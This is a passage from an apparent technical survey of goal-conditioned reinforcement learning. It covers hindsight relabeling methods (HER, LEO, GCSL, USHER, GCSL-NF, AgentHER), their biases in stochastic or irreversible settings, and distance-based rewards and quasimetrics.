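The pick-and-place policy then ran on a physical Fetch arm, where a separate network estimated the box's position from the robot's head camera. The policy succeeded in only two of five trials because it had trained on exact positions and could not handle small errors in the estimates. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in five of five. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the behavior can work outside the simulator.

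Sparse rewards worked better than shaped ones, which give credit for getting closer to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried penalizing the remaining distance and rewarding each reduction in distance, using both plain and squared distances. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with any of these rewards. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push usually moved it farther from the goal.

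A year later, Plappert and colleagues compared sparse and distance-based rewards on new versions of the arm tasks and on a simulated hand with 24 joints, again with five seeds. HER did best with sparse rewards, but it also learned from distance-based rewards, so the earlier failure was not universal. Without HER, distance-based rewards were usually easier to learn from, which suggests that the advantage of sparse rewards depends on relabeling. On the hand tasks, DDPG alone often learned nothing, while HER produced at least partly successful policies for turning a block, an egg and a pen, with the pen remaining the hardest.

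### Which goals to substitute

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules for choosing substitute goals. In three of them, $k$ is the number of substitutes per transition.

| Rule | Where the substitute goals come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the episode | Solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly |
| Future | $k$ random states later in the same episode | Solved these two and, with $k$ = 4 or 8, sliding as well |
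| Episode | $k$ random states from anywhere in the same episode | Solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly |
| Random | $k$ random states from all of training so far | Did not match the other rules on pushing and pick-and-place |

It makes sense that "future" outperforms "episode", because an action cannot help reach a state that came before it. With $k = 4$, relabeled copies make up four fifths of the buffer. Performance fell above $k = 8$, which "Hindsight Experience Replay" attributes to the small share of transitions that kept their original goals.

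The designer also has to decide which properties of the chosen state count as the goal. Many recent methods for fixed datasets use the entire state, including the arm's joint angles and the speed of every part. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) showed how much this choice of $m(s)$ can hurt performance. One state can satisfy many goals, so a recording that ends with the mug on the coaster and the gripper raised is a success for "this mug position", "this gripper height" and both together.

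Their method draws a random list of zeros and ones for each relabeled transition, with one entry per state variable. Only variables marked 1 have to match the reference state, and the network receives the list as an input. They tested it with five learning algorithms on five of the robot-arm datasets in the OGBench benchmark. Average success was 24.5% with entire states as goals, 55.0% with the random lists, and 60.6% when they specified in advance which variables the benchmark would test. For a point moving through a maze, where the state contains little besides the position, all three versions scored between 47% and 48%.

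A user could also change the goal after training by giving the network a different list. The same trained network could put a cube in a given position, turn it to a given angle or bring the gripper to a given place. Matching the cube's position and orientation at the same time remained difficult.

### Learning about every goal at once

Picking good substitute goals would be unnecessary if the agent could learn about every goal from every transition. One way to do this is to store each transition once per goal, but with the 512 goals of the Craftax benchmark, that makes every batch 512 times larger. Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), published by Matthews and colleagues in May 2026, avoids the larger batches. Its network takes only the state as input, not the goal, and outputs a table with a Q-value for every combination of goal and action. The program computes a reward for each of the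 512 goals and updates the whole table in one pass. To pursue a particular goal, the agent looks up that goal's entries.

LEO ran only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, and 264 times faster than storing every transition under every goal. It doesn't need $m(s)$ either, so it suits goals such as "collect 1 wood", where a single state can satisfy many goals at once, but the program must still be able to test each goal.

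On the full Craftax game, LEO clearly outperformed the same Q-learning method with HER, averaged over all goals and five seeds. It did worse than HER on a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, and often did worse on easy goals in the full game. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a network that has to produce answers for 512 goals cannot devote its capacity to the one the agent is pursuing.

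They addressed this by training an ordinary goal-conditioned network on the same data and using LEO to guide it. The ordinary network never learned to collect coal by itself. With LEO's rough estimates mixed in, the agent occasionally got some, and the ordinary network learned from these successes until it was much better at the task than LEO. The combination performed best on both versions of the game, but it requires a list of goals short enough for the network's output. For continuous positions, Matthews and colleagues used a grid of points, which would not work for goals with many dimensions.

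### Imitating relabeled episodes

All of these methods learn values. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, did without them. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), treats every episode as a demonstration of how to reach the states that it visited. The agent pursues some goal for $T$ steps. The program then takes each state $s_t$ together with each later state $s_{t+h}$ and adds a training example: in state $s_t$, with goal $s_{t+h}$ and $h$ steps left, the right action is $a_t$. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions more probable,

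$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, g = s_{t+h},\, h)\big],$$

and the agent collects new episodes with the improved policy. An episode of 50 steps yields 1,225 examples. The method uses no reward, no discount factor and no Q-function.

A failed attempt can be a perfect demonstration under the definition Ghosh and colleagues use, where success means being at the goal when time runs out and a shorter route earns nothing extra. In the four-bit puzzle, the agent went from 0000 to 0001 by flipping bits 2, 4 and 2. Flipping bit 4 alone would have been enough, but an agent that must be at 0001 after exactly three flips has to waste two of them. With $h$ as an input, GCSL is right to copy the detour. Without $h$, the policy learns to sometimes take the detour and sometimes the direct route, depending on how often each appears in the data. Q-learning would compare the two first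 moves, valued at −1.9 and 0, and choose the direct one.

Q-learning can also combine episodes. If one episode goes from 0000 to 0100 and another from 0100 to 0110, the Bellman equation links them, and the agent learns that 0110 is reachable from 0000. GCSL has no training example for that pair, so it depends on the network to generalize.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that their objective gives a lower bound on the probability of success $J$:

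$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\,\alpha^2 + C,$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data, and $C$ does not depend on $\pi$. The bound is loose. At $T = 50$ the middle term is $9{,}800\,\alpha^2$, so a difference of just 0.01 costs 0.98, while $J$ itself cannot exceed 1. It supports small changes to the policy with fresh data in between, and when the researchers kept the data-collecting policy fixed, learning was indeed much slower.

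GCSL worked better than the bound suggests. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with PPO and with HER combined with a successor of DDPG on five simulated tasks. GCSL ended much closer to the goal when pushing an object and when turning one with a robotic claw. It was slightly better at landing a spacecraft and slightly worse than PPO at opening a door. It was less sensitive to training settings than HER, and its routes were fairly direct despite the theory.

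Imitation has worked less well on fixed datasets. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) lists success rates on OGBench for imitation of relabeled episodes and for methods that learn values. With one cube, imitation reached 6% and a standard form of Q-learning reached 68%. For a four-legged robot in the large maze, imitation reached 24% and the best older value-based method reached 91%. GCSL can act again and replace a poor demonstration with a better one, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset cannot.

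In *GCHR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine both approaches by training a policy to choose actions with high Q-values and to imitate the recorded actions for relabeled goals. They also train it to imitate the actions that a slightly older copy of the policy would take if it were pursuing other goals visited in the same episode. This gives the policy actions to imitate even when no recorded episode leads from the current state to the goal. They report better results than HER and earlier imitation methods on navigation and object-handling tasks. Their theory assumes that all states satisfying a goal can reach one another. This is reasonable when the goal is for a robot to stand at a given spot, but not when the goal is to place a mug on a coaster, because a mug that broke on the way cannot become intact again.

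### Distant goals can spoil nearby ones

"Future" relabeling pairs an action with any later state in the episode as its goal. In experiments published in October 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that including distant goals can make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. Ordinary tests can hardly reveal this, since distant goals are harder to reach anyway. The researchers therefore used an oracle planner, a program that knows the best route and gives the agent one nearby subgoal after another. They varied only the distances of the relabeled goals in training, keeping the task and the distance to each subgoal the same.

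The experiments used simulated arms that rearrange two, three or four cubes or operate several objects in one scene, with three seeds each. As the training goals became more distant, policies trained by imitation got much worse at reaching the nearby subgoals. Policies trained with values declined less, though the amount depended on the method. Adding random states unrelated to the episode as goals harmed every method.

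Zhou and colleagues explain this by how much information the goal provides about the action. In the bit puzzle, suppose the agent flips bits at random from 0000. If the relabeled goal is the next state, it identifies the flip. If the goal is 1111, reached four steps later, the agent must have flipped each bit once, and all 24 orders are equally likely, so the goal provides no information about which bit was flipped first. They prove that, in general, the mutual information between action and goal, given the current state, never rises as the goal moves further into the future. It falls when different routes lead to the same goal, as when an arm can put away three cubes in six orders.

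If most training goals give little information about the next action, a network can do well while largely ignoring its goal input. Because the same network handles all distances, it then ignores nearby goals too. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly the chosen action responded to small changes in the goal and in the state. When training goals were more distant, the action responded less to the goal and more to the state at every distance they tested. Value learning helps somewhat because Q-values provide further information about which action suits the goal. This benefit also shrinks with distance, because the values of different actions become nearly equal.

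Zhou and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect by training one policy only on nearby goals and using it to teach a second policy that handled all distances. In an existing method, the second policy learns to copy the first one's actions. They also trained it to copy how those actions change when the state changes slightly.

| Task | Copying actions only | Copying responses too |
|---|---|---|
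| Rearrange two cubes | 40% | 57% |
| Rearrange three cubes | 4% | 30% |
| Rearrange four cubes | 0% | 3% |
| Move one cube among three | 18% | 74% |
| Move one cube among four | 2% | 35% |

The large gains on moving a single cube suggest that the other cubes had interfered with the old policies. The second policy also responded more to its goal, although the training had only matched responses to the state. The method needs much more computation.

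An experiment by Ghosh and colleagues seems to show the opposite, since GCSL got worse when they relabeled only with goals at most three steps ahead. But their agent had to reach distant goals without a planner, and this limit meant it never trained on any. An agent without a planner needs distant goals in its training data, while one that follows nearby subgoals may be better off with few of them. Zhou and colleagues found that performance could remain strong when distant goals were present but rare, and they recommend treating the range of relabeled goals as a design choice.

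### Relabeling failures in words

Many robots now take their goals as sentences. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Relabeling its failures requires a sentence that describes what the robot did. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Xu, Jiang and colleagues generated these sentences with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video.

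Learning from Hindsight trains its robot with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The robot attempts each instruction eight times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, none is above average and the robot learns nothing from the group. When a group's average score is below 0.8, the method picks one of the group's failed attempts at random. The vision-language model receives the video of that attempt and a list of objects in the scene, and either writes a short instruction that fits what happened or answers "Nothing". In a separate query, the model scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unsure. The policy then trains on the original and relabeled groups together, so any errors in the new labels go directly into the training data.

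GRPO is not an off-policy method, so swapping the instruction requires a correction. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, and multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. Over a long robot episode, the product has a median of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, so most of the data would have almost no weight in training. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step, which has a median of 0.94 but introduces some bias. The robot learned less with the exact correction than with plain GRPO.

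Learning from Hindsight was first tested in simulation on "close the microwave", a task on which the initial policy never succeeded. Its failures included pulling the door open and putting a mug inside, and both could be relabeled as successes at other tasks. After 60 training steps, the policy trained with relabeling succeeded 60% of the time, while plain GRPO was still at zero. The next experiment used 40 tasks with familiar scenes and new instructions, and was run with four seeds. Learning from Hindsight matched GRPO's best average improvement after 6 training steps instead of about 30, using about a fifth of the robot attempts. It also beat a version of GRPO that gave credit for partial progress.

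On ten of these tasks, they also tested imitating the relabeled attempts. After 20 steps, the success rate was 1.5% for imitation, 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight.

Xu and colleagues tested relabeling on a physical Franka arm with the instruction "put the green container in the bowl", which the initial policy never managed to follow. It often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction was. After 160 attempts, with a person judging success on the original instruction, the policy's success rate was 56% with relabeling and 22% without. The gap is large, but it comes from a single task.

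The gain depends on matching the right instruction to each attempt. Random scores, which also give GRPO differences to learn from, helped very little. With further training, success on the microwave task reached 94%, but it was 0% when Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups and left the scores unchanged. The method also needs varied failures, because if the robot makes the same mistake every time, the vision-language model has few different tasks to find in the recordings.

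## Where relabeled experience misleads the agent

Hindsight relabeling chooses a goal for each attempt after the outcome is known, so every relabeled attempt counts as a success. The agent therefore sees many examples of reaching goals and few of missing them. It can overestimate how reliably its actions lead to outcomes that were partly due to chance, and it may never learn that some goals are impossible. When goals are sentences, a model has to write the new goal, and it may describe something the agent didn't do, in which case the attempt is wrongly labeled a success.

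### Luck counted as skill

Suppose an agent has one step to reach a goal $g$ and can choose between two actions. The safe action reaches $g$ 80% of the time, and the gamble reaches it 10% of the time. The agent has tried the safe action 100 times, always while pursuing $g$. It has tried the gamble 10 times while pursuing $g$ and 1,000 times while pursuing other goals. The program stores every trial twice, once under the goal the agent was pursuing and once under the goal it reached.

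| | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with $g$ as the goal | 100 (80 reach $g$) | 10 (1 reaches $g$) |
| Trials with another goal | 0 | 1,000 (100 reach $g$) |
| Relabeled copies for $g$ | 80, all successes | 101, all successes |
| Successes among all copies labeled $g$ | 160 of 180 | 102 of 111 |
| Estimated chance of reaching $g$ | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| True chance | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The agent now prefers the gamble. Relabeling added 181 copies for $g$, all successes, but none of the 900 trials in which the agent gambled while pursuing another goal and missed $g$. If the program had labeled all 1,010 gambles with $g$, 101 would have been successes and the estimate would have been correct. LEO avoids the error this way, by updating every goal from every transition.

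More experience does not always correct the estimate. If the agent tried the gamble only when pursuing $g$, about five more attempts would lower its estimate for the gamble below its estimate for the safe action. But if the agent keeps making 100 attempts at other goals for every attempt at $g$, and gambles each time, the accidental successes continue and the estimate stays at 0.92.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, showed how to produce this error in any environment with a finite number of states by adding an action that moves the agent to a random state and keeps it there. In the four-bit puzzle, this would be a button that sets all four bits at random and then locks them. The button produces 1110 in one press out of 16, but after relabeling with the final state, every press counts as a success. Blier and Ollivier proved that HER overrates such an action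 for every goal, from every state in which the agent can still move. In their simulation of a space with noisy movement, the agent trained with HER learned to choose this action every time.

They also proved that HER has no such bias in a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result in the same state. Chance plays no part in the result, so choosing the goal afterward does not change which results go with which actions. This helps explain why HER works so well on simulated robot arms, whose physics is deterministic. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every target from every starting state.

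Blier and Ollivier designed several methods that avoid this bias in stochastic environments. One of them, δ-DQN, raises the value of the goal that the current state satisfies, then updates the value of another goal drawn independently of the outcome. On average, the second update cancels any excess from the first. The method learned in the environment with the random jump but failed on the simulated pushing task that HER can solve. Its updates vary widely between samples, and its network must represent values that are very large near the goal and tiny elsewhere.

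### Correcting the weights

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) keeps hindsight goals but changes how much each example counts, to correct what it describes as survivorship bias. If a hazard can stop a robot, the program will pick a hindsight goal beyond the hazard only after attempts in which the robot got through.

One of their test environments has a square that stops the robot 75% of the time. Assume that a robot that gets through always reaches the goal on the other side. Among the relabeled copies for this goal, the robot gets through every time. Reweighting these copies cannot correct the estimate, because there are no failures among them to count more heavily. USHER therefore also labels some transitions with goals drawn at random from all possible goals. It then gives each example the weight

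$$W = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{\alpha\,p(g \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,p(g \mid s')}.$$

Here $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the program will later pick $g$ as a hindsight goal, before the action's outcome is known. The term $p(g \mid s')$ is the same probability once the next state is known, and $\alpha$ is the share of random goals.

Suppose half of the copies for this goal come from each source. The robot then gets through in 62.5% of them and stops in 37.5%. Getting through makes the program four times as likely to pick the goal, so these copies receive a weight of $1/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 4) = 0.4$. The program never picks the goal after the robot stops, so those copies receive a weight of $1/0.5 = 2$. The weighted shares are $62.5 \times 0.4 = 25$ and $37.5 \times 2 = 75$, which are the true odds.

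USHER has to learn these probabilities from experience, so its value network has an extra output for them. The network also takes two goals as inputs, the one the policy was pursuing and the one that determines the reward. These are separate inputs because the policy's goal affects where the robot is likely to end up.

Extreme weights make training noisy, and Schramm and colleagues got the best performance by keeping weights between about 0.77 and 1.3. In the example above, these limits would leave the estimated chance of getting through at about 50%, twice the true figure. Limits of 0.5 and 2 would lower the estimate to about 29%. Schramm and colleagues report that limits at least this wide leave negligible bias in most of their environments.

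USHER took the longer, safe route around the hazard, while HER took the short one. In a driving simulation, HER ran a red light and USHER waited. In another simulation, a robot threw a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind that could blow the ball off course. Over five training runs, USHER reached a 75% success rate and HER 55%. The two performed equally well on the deterministic arm tasks of reaching, pushing and sliding, so the correction seems to do little harm where it isn't needed, though it requires about 2.5 times as many network evaluations.

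The evidence from hardware is weaker than the evidence from simulation. A wheeled robot had a short route that an obstacle could block, and a longer one around it. In simulation, the robot succeeded almost every time with USHER. With HER, it kept driving into the obstacle and succeeded about half the time. The physical robot replayed action sequences from the simulation and succeeded in six of ten trials with USHER and four of ten with HER, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

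The correction also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing task violates this, since the wind stays the same for a whole episode and the robot cannot observe it. USHER underestimated its returns there but still beat HER.

### Goals that no action can reach

In many environments, an agent can take steps that it cannot undo. For example, a mug that has fallen off the table stays on the floor if the arm cannot reach that far. Relabeling from the same episode pairs each state only with goals that the agent reached from that state, so it never pairs the mug on the floor with a position on the table. A network trained on these pairs sees no examples of impossible goals, so it may predict that such a goal is close.

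The problem is most serious for agents that choose their own intermediate targets. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) studied agents with a generator, a learned model that proposes states to aim for or predicts what comes next. For their main experiments, they built a grid game where the agent must avoid lava and collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. The agent can pick up the items in either order but cannot put them down.

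Impossible targets fall into two classes. A *permanently infeasible* target matches no state of the game, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it. A *temporarily infeasible* target is a real state that the agent cannot reach from its current state. For example, once the agent has the sword, it cannot reach any state without the sword. A target can also stand for a set of states, in which case it is infeasible only if every state in the set is infeasible.

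About 3% of the generator's proposals were permanently infeasible and about 5% temporarily infeasible. Even these small shares matter because a planner compares many proposals and picks the one that looks best. If errors are independent, a set of 20 proposals will include at least one infeasible target about 81% of the time. If the planner mistakes that target for a shortcut, it will choose it over a real route. False shortcuts also arise when an agent searches a graph of remembered states.

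Zhao and colleagues added a separate evaluator that estimates the number of steps $D$ to a target and rejects targets that seem out of reach. Its learning rule is

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g),$$

where $D(s',g)$ is 0 if the next state satisfies the target and infinite if the episode ends there without satisfying it. With an impossible target, the count never returns to zero, so repeated updates keep pushing the estimate up. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a limit, 16 in the experiments. A planner can add up these probabilities to find the chance of arriving within five steps, for instance.

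The rule works only if impossible targets appear in the training data. Ordinary relabeling leaves them out, so the researchers added two strategies:

- *Generate* relabels a stored transition with a target that the generator proposes at that moment. The evaluator can then learn about the same kinds of impossible targets that it will have to judge during planning.
- *Pertask* relabels a transition with a state from any earlier episode of the same task. If the agent took the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, this can pair "sword but no shield" with "shield but no sword", which is unreachable.

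Half of the training pairs each came from within a single episode, a quarter came from *generate*, and a quarter came from *pertask*. *Pertask* extends HER's "random" rule, which worked poorly for training policies. Here the unrelated targets train only the evaluator, which needs examples of failure, while the policy can keep learning from goals it has reached.

Zhao and colleagues trained agents on 50 versions of the game and tested them on new ones, with 20 random seeds. They added the evaluator to two existing planning agents. Skipper builds a graph of candidate targets and looks for the best path through it, while LEAP searches for a single sequence of targets. With the evaluator, both chose impossible targets less often and performed better on new versions. LEAP is more fragile because one impossible target ruins its whole plan. It failed so often on the standard 12-by-12 grid that the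 researchers had to test it on an 8-by-8 one.

The best mixture depended on which kinds of impossible targets were common. In the sword game, Skipper did best when half of its relabeled targets came from earlier episodes and none from the generator. In a simpler game with no irreversible steps, it did best with half from the generator. A designer who doesn't know which kinds of impossible targets to expect would want some targets from earlier episodes and some from the generator.

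They also tested Dyna, an agent that learns from imagined transitions as well as real ones. The agent ignored an imagined transition if the evaluator estimated less than a 5% chance of reaching the next state in one step, which improved its performance considerably. All these results come from small grid worlds, where a program can compute the true distances. The team also wrote a version for DreamerV2, an agent that learns from camera images, but lacked the computing power to evaluate it.

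### Learning from the goal the agent missed

An agent that imitates relabeled episodes has even fewer failures to learn from. HER keeps each attempt under its original goal as well as the relabeled one, but GCSL drops the original goal. An agent that always drives right will therefore collect perfect demonstrations of reaching places on the right, and nothing in its training data will show that driving right fails when the goal is on the left.

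*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* addresses this with a method called GCSL-NF, for "negative feedback". Its network estimates the probability $p_\theta(g \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ will lead to goal $g$. Training uses each episode twice. For goals that the agent reached, it raises the probability assigned to the recorded action. For the original goal, it moves the probability toward a score for how close the agent came, by minimizing

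$$L_o = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,T-t}\, H\big(p_\theta(g \mid s_t,a_t),\; p_\varphi(s_T,g)\big)\big].$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how far a predicted probability is from its target. The score $p_\varphi(s_T,g)$ estimates whether the final state is close to the goal, and the factor $\gamma^{T-t}$ gives more weight to actions near the end. If the agent finishes far from its goal, the score is low and the actions that led there become less likely for that goal.

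The score comes from another learned network, so the method needs no reward function. This network trains on pairs of states from recorded episodes. Pairs a few steps apart in the same episode are positive examples, while pairs more than $n$ steps apart or from different episodes are negative. The main experiments used $n = 5$. The resulting measure reflects the routes the agent can take.

In a test with five seeds, an agent moving a point around an obstacle got stuck when it received only positive feedback and improved slowly when it received only negative feedback. It did best with both, and the share of the training signal that came from missed goals grew as the agent got better.

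In another test, the researchers first trained each agent for ten steps to move right regardless of its goal, then let it learn normally. GCSL and HER with a deep Q-network never recovered. GCSL-NF recovered almost completely, as did contrastive RL, which also trains on negative examples. When they later moved all the goals to the opposite room of a four-room maze, GCSL-NF again adapted and returned to its earlier accuracy.

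GCSL-NF's advantage over HER is harder to judge. On a simulated pushing task, GCSL-NF succeeded while HER with DDPG failed to learn. But Andrychowicz and colleagues had used HER with DDPG to solve a very similar task almost perfectly, so differences in tuning or training time may explain the result. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* acknowledges that its comparisons cannot rule out tuning effects.

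Relabeling can also make an attempt that breaks a rule count as a success. In one experiment, the agent had to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one by way of a third corner. The direct route breaks this rule, but after relabeling, it becomes a successful example of how to reach the place where the agent ended up. The researchers had to remove such shortcuts from the positive examples and mark the whole attempt as a failure. For HER, they had to apply the penalty for breaking the rule to the relabeled copies as well as the originals. GCSL-NF learned the detour more reliably than HER.

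An agent can miss a goal because it acted badly, because a disturbance pushed it off course, or because the goal was impossible. GCSL-NF gives the same negative feedback in all three cases. It also relies on the learned score to recognize failure. When the agent observes range-sensor readings instead of coordinates, unrelated places can look alike, so the score may be high even when the agent is far from its goal.

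### When a model writes the new goal

When a model describes an attempt incorrectly, the relabeled attempt enters the training data as a false success. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, measured how often this happens with language-model agents that use websites and software tools.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts by GPT-3.5 Turbo on WebArena, a benchmark with tasks on shopping sites, Reddit, GitLab, maps and Wikipedia. The method processes each failure in four steps:

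1. A detector discards attempts that contain nothing useful or have serious flaws, such as invented observations.
2. An extractor lists what the agent actually found or did.
3. The relabeler, GPT-4o mini, reads this list and writes an instruction that the attempt would fulfill perfectly. It also gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
4. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the full attempt and the new instruction and gives its own score.

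If both scores reach a threshold (0.5 worked best), the attempt becomes a training example for the new instruction, with its recorded actions unchanged. Otherwise, the relabeler can try again, up to three tries in total. This produced 2,144 new examples from the 3,000 failures for $2.98.

Three annotators then judged samples of the accepted examples without seeing the original task or the scores. With the relabeler alone, 10 of 169 examples (5.9%) were wrong, compared with 4 of 137 (2.9%) when the verifier was added. With so few errors, the improvement is plausible but the exact rates are uncertain. A version that used Qwen for both roles had an error rate of 4.4%. On ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that require calling software services, the full method's error rate was 4.0%. The filter also discards good data, since the annotators approved 38.7% of the WebArena examples it had rejected.

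Ding trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on different versions of the data and tested it on 200 WebArena tasks that had played no part in data collection:

| Training data | Success rate | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 17.8% | – |
| Failures added with random instructions | 20.4% | – |
| Relabeling without a confidence threshold | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| Relabeler without a separate verifier | 25.7% | 5.9% |
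| Relabeler and verifier | 26.5% | 2.9% |

Results were better when labels were more accurate, although the verifier added less than a point. Random instructions still gave about 30% of the full gain, so part of the benefit seems to come from something other than correct labels. In the robot experiments by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, shuffling the new instructions left success at zero. Across four models and both benchmarks, the full method beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Repeating the process with new failures helped less, raising the result from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%.

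The error rates may also miss some mistakes. A fallback rule accepts certain instructions without the verifier's approval if the relabeler's confidence is at least 80% of the threshold. One of the two examples that Ding presents as correct looks wrong. The agent had to list a user's open GitLab issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. It found 11 open issues, filtered them down to the 8 with recent updates, and answered that there were 8 open issues and none were old. The new instruction asks for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models approved this instruction because the agent had found 11 issues with the required details, but the agent's final answer mentions only 8 and doesn't list them. A model trained on this example would learn to give an incomplete answer.

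In the other example, the agent had to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu that was open after 9 p.m. on Sundays. It found none with a star, so the new instruction is to find the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The new label seems accurate, but it leaves out the conditions that made the task hard. Failures to meet a condition made up 30.7% of the WebArena failures. Relabeling them this way gives a model practice at easier requests without showing it how to meet the missing conditions.

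Ding uses the original task as a negative example. A further training step trains the model to assign the recorded actions a higher probability under the new instruction than under the original one. Without this step, the success rate fell from 26.5% to 24.0%. Because the attempt failed at the original task, the negative example is valid even when the relabeler describes the outcome incorrectly.

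## Distance to the goal as a reward

Hindsight relabeling handles sparse rewards by changing the goal. A more direct approach is to reward the agent for getting closer to the goal. The designer picks a distance $d(s,g)$ between the current state and the goal and sets the reward to $-d(s,g)$, so a step that brings the agent nearer gets a higher reward than one that does not. Andrychowicz and colleagues had no success with rewards of this kind, but Plappert and colleagues did. The choice of distance matters a lot because training will reduce it whether or not the agent completes the task.

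### Distances with a direction

A *metric* is a distance that meets four conditions. It is zero from any point to itself, positive between different points, and the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality:

$$d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z).$$

In words, going from $x$ to $z$ through $y$ is never shorter than the shortest way from $x$ to $z$. A *quasimetric* must satisfy all of these conditions except symmetry.

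Suppose a door leads from a hall into a kitchen in one step and locks behind the agent. The way back goes through the garden and takes nine steps. The distance is then 1 from hall to kitchen and 9 from kitchen to hall. A quasimetric allows this difference, but a metric doesn't because it must be symmetric. A network with a symmetric output predicts the same distance for both trips. If it minimizes squared error on equal numbers of examples of each trip, it predicts 5, which overestimates the trip to the kitchen by four steps and underestimates the trip back by the same amount.

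Gravity makes many changes faster in one direction than in the other. An arm can knock a mug off a table much faster than it can put it back. In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) trained the same method with a quasimetric, which lets distance depend on direction, and with a symmetric distance. They tested both versions in MountainCar, a simulated task where a car has to get up a hill. On a scale where an agent with full knowledge of the physics scores 100, both versions scored about 96 at reaching the hilltop. When the goal was one of nine other combinations of position and speed, the quasimetric version scored 86 and the symmetric one 73.

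### Counting steps

The temporal distance from $s$ to $g$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. It is a quasimetric when the agent takes the best route, and a value function already contains it. If reaching a goal $d$ steps away is worth $V = \gamma^d$, then $\log V = d \log \gamma$, and

$$d = \frac{\log V}{\log \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula converts a value of 0.81 to a distance of 2, but in the corridor from the section on value functions, a goal with that value was three steps away. The agent there received its reward on the step that reached the goal, so the value was $\gamma^{d-1}$ and the formula gives a distance one step too small. Papers differ in which convention they use, and some use both. In *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019) define a value that equals 1 for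 a goal one step away, then give the value at $h$ steps as $\gamma^h$.

The missing step does not change which of two states is closer to the goal, but it breaks the triangle inequality. In the corridor, the uncorrected formula puts cell 5 at distance 0 from cell 4, cell 7 at distance 1 from cell 5, and cell 7 at distance 2 from cell 4. Going by way of cell 5 would then be shorter than the shortest route. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, avoid the problem by comparing the value with that of being at the goal already:

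$$d(s,g) = \log V(g,g) - \log V(s,g).$$

Dividing the result by $-\log\gamma$ turns it into steps.

Converting a value to a distance with $V = \gamma^d$ gives the number of steps only if the agent is certain to arrive. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a route that reaches the goal in two steps half of the time and otherwise ends in a trap has a value of 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405, which converts to 8.6 steps. A route that always takes three steps has a distance of 3. The converted distance combines speed with reliability, so it is useful for choosing a route but does not measure how long the trip takes.

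### Straight lines

For a robot that knows its coordinates, the obvious choice is the straight-line distance. Suppose the agent stands in front of a long wall with the goal one meter away on the other side. The only gap is five meters to the right, so the way around takes eleven steps of one meter. The returns for staying put and for walking around are:

| Reward at each step | $\gamma$ | Stay at the wall | Walk around |
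|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the straight-line distance | 0.9 | −10 | −20.1 |
| Minus the straight-line distance | 0.99 | −100 | −29.7 |
| −1 until arrival | 0.9 | −10 | −6.5 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, standing at the wall forever is the best policy under the distance reward, so more training will only reinforce this behavior. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking around the wall is better, but each of the first five steps lowers the reward, so an agent that explores by varying its actions slightly may never get past them. The sparse reward does not have this problem, but the agent must first reach the goal by chance.

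Straight-line distance can be misleading even without obstacles. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) describes a vehicle that can turn and drive forward or backward but not sideways. It can shift slightly to one side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. A parking space two meters to its side may take many such maneuvers to reach, while a spot two meters ahead takes a single forward drive.

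In Singh and colleagues' cloth-draping baseline, the reward measured the gripper's distance to its target rather than whether the cloth covered the box. The gripper went straight to its target and left the box uncovered, because no straight path can drape the cloth.

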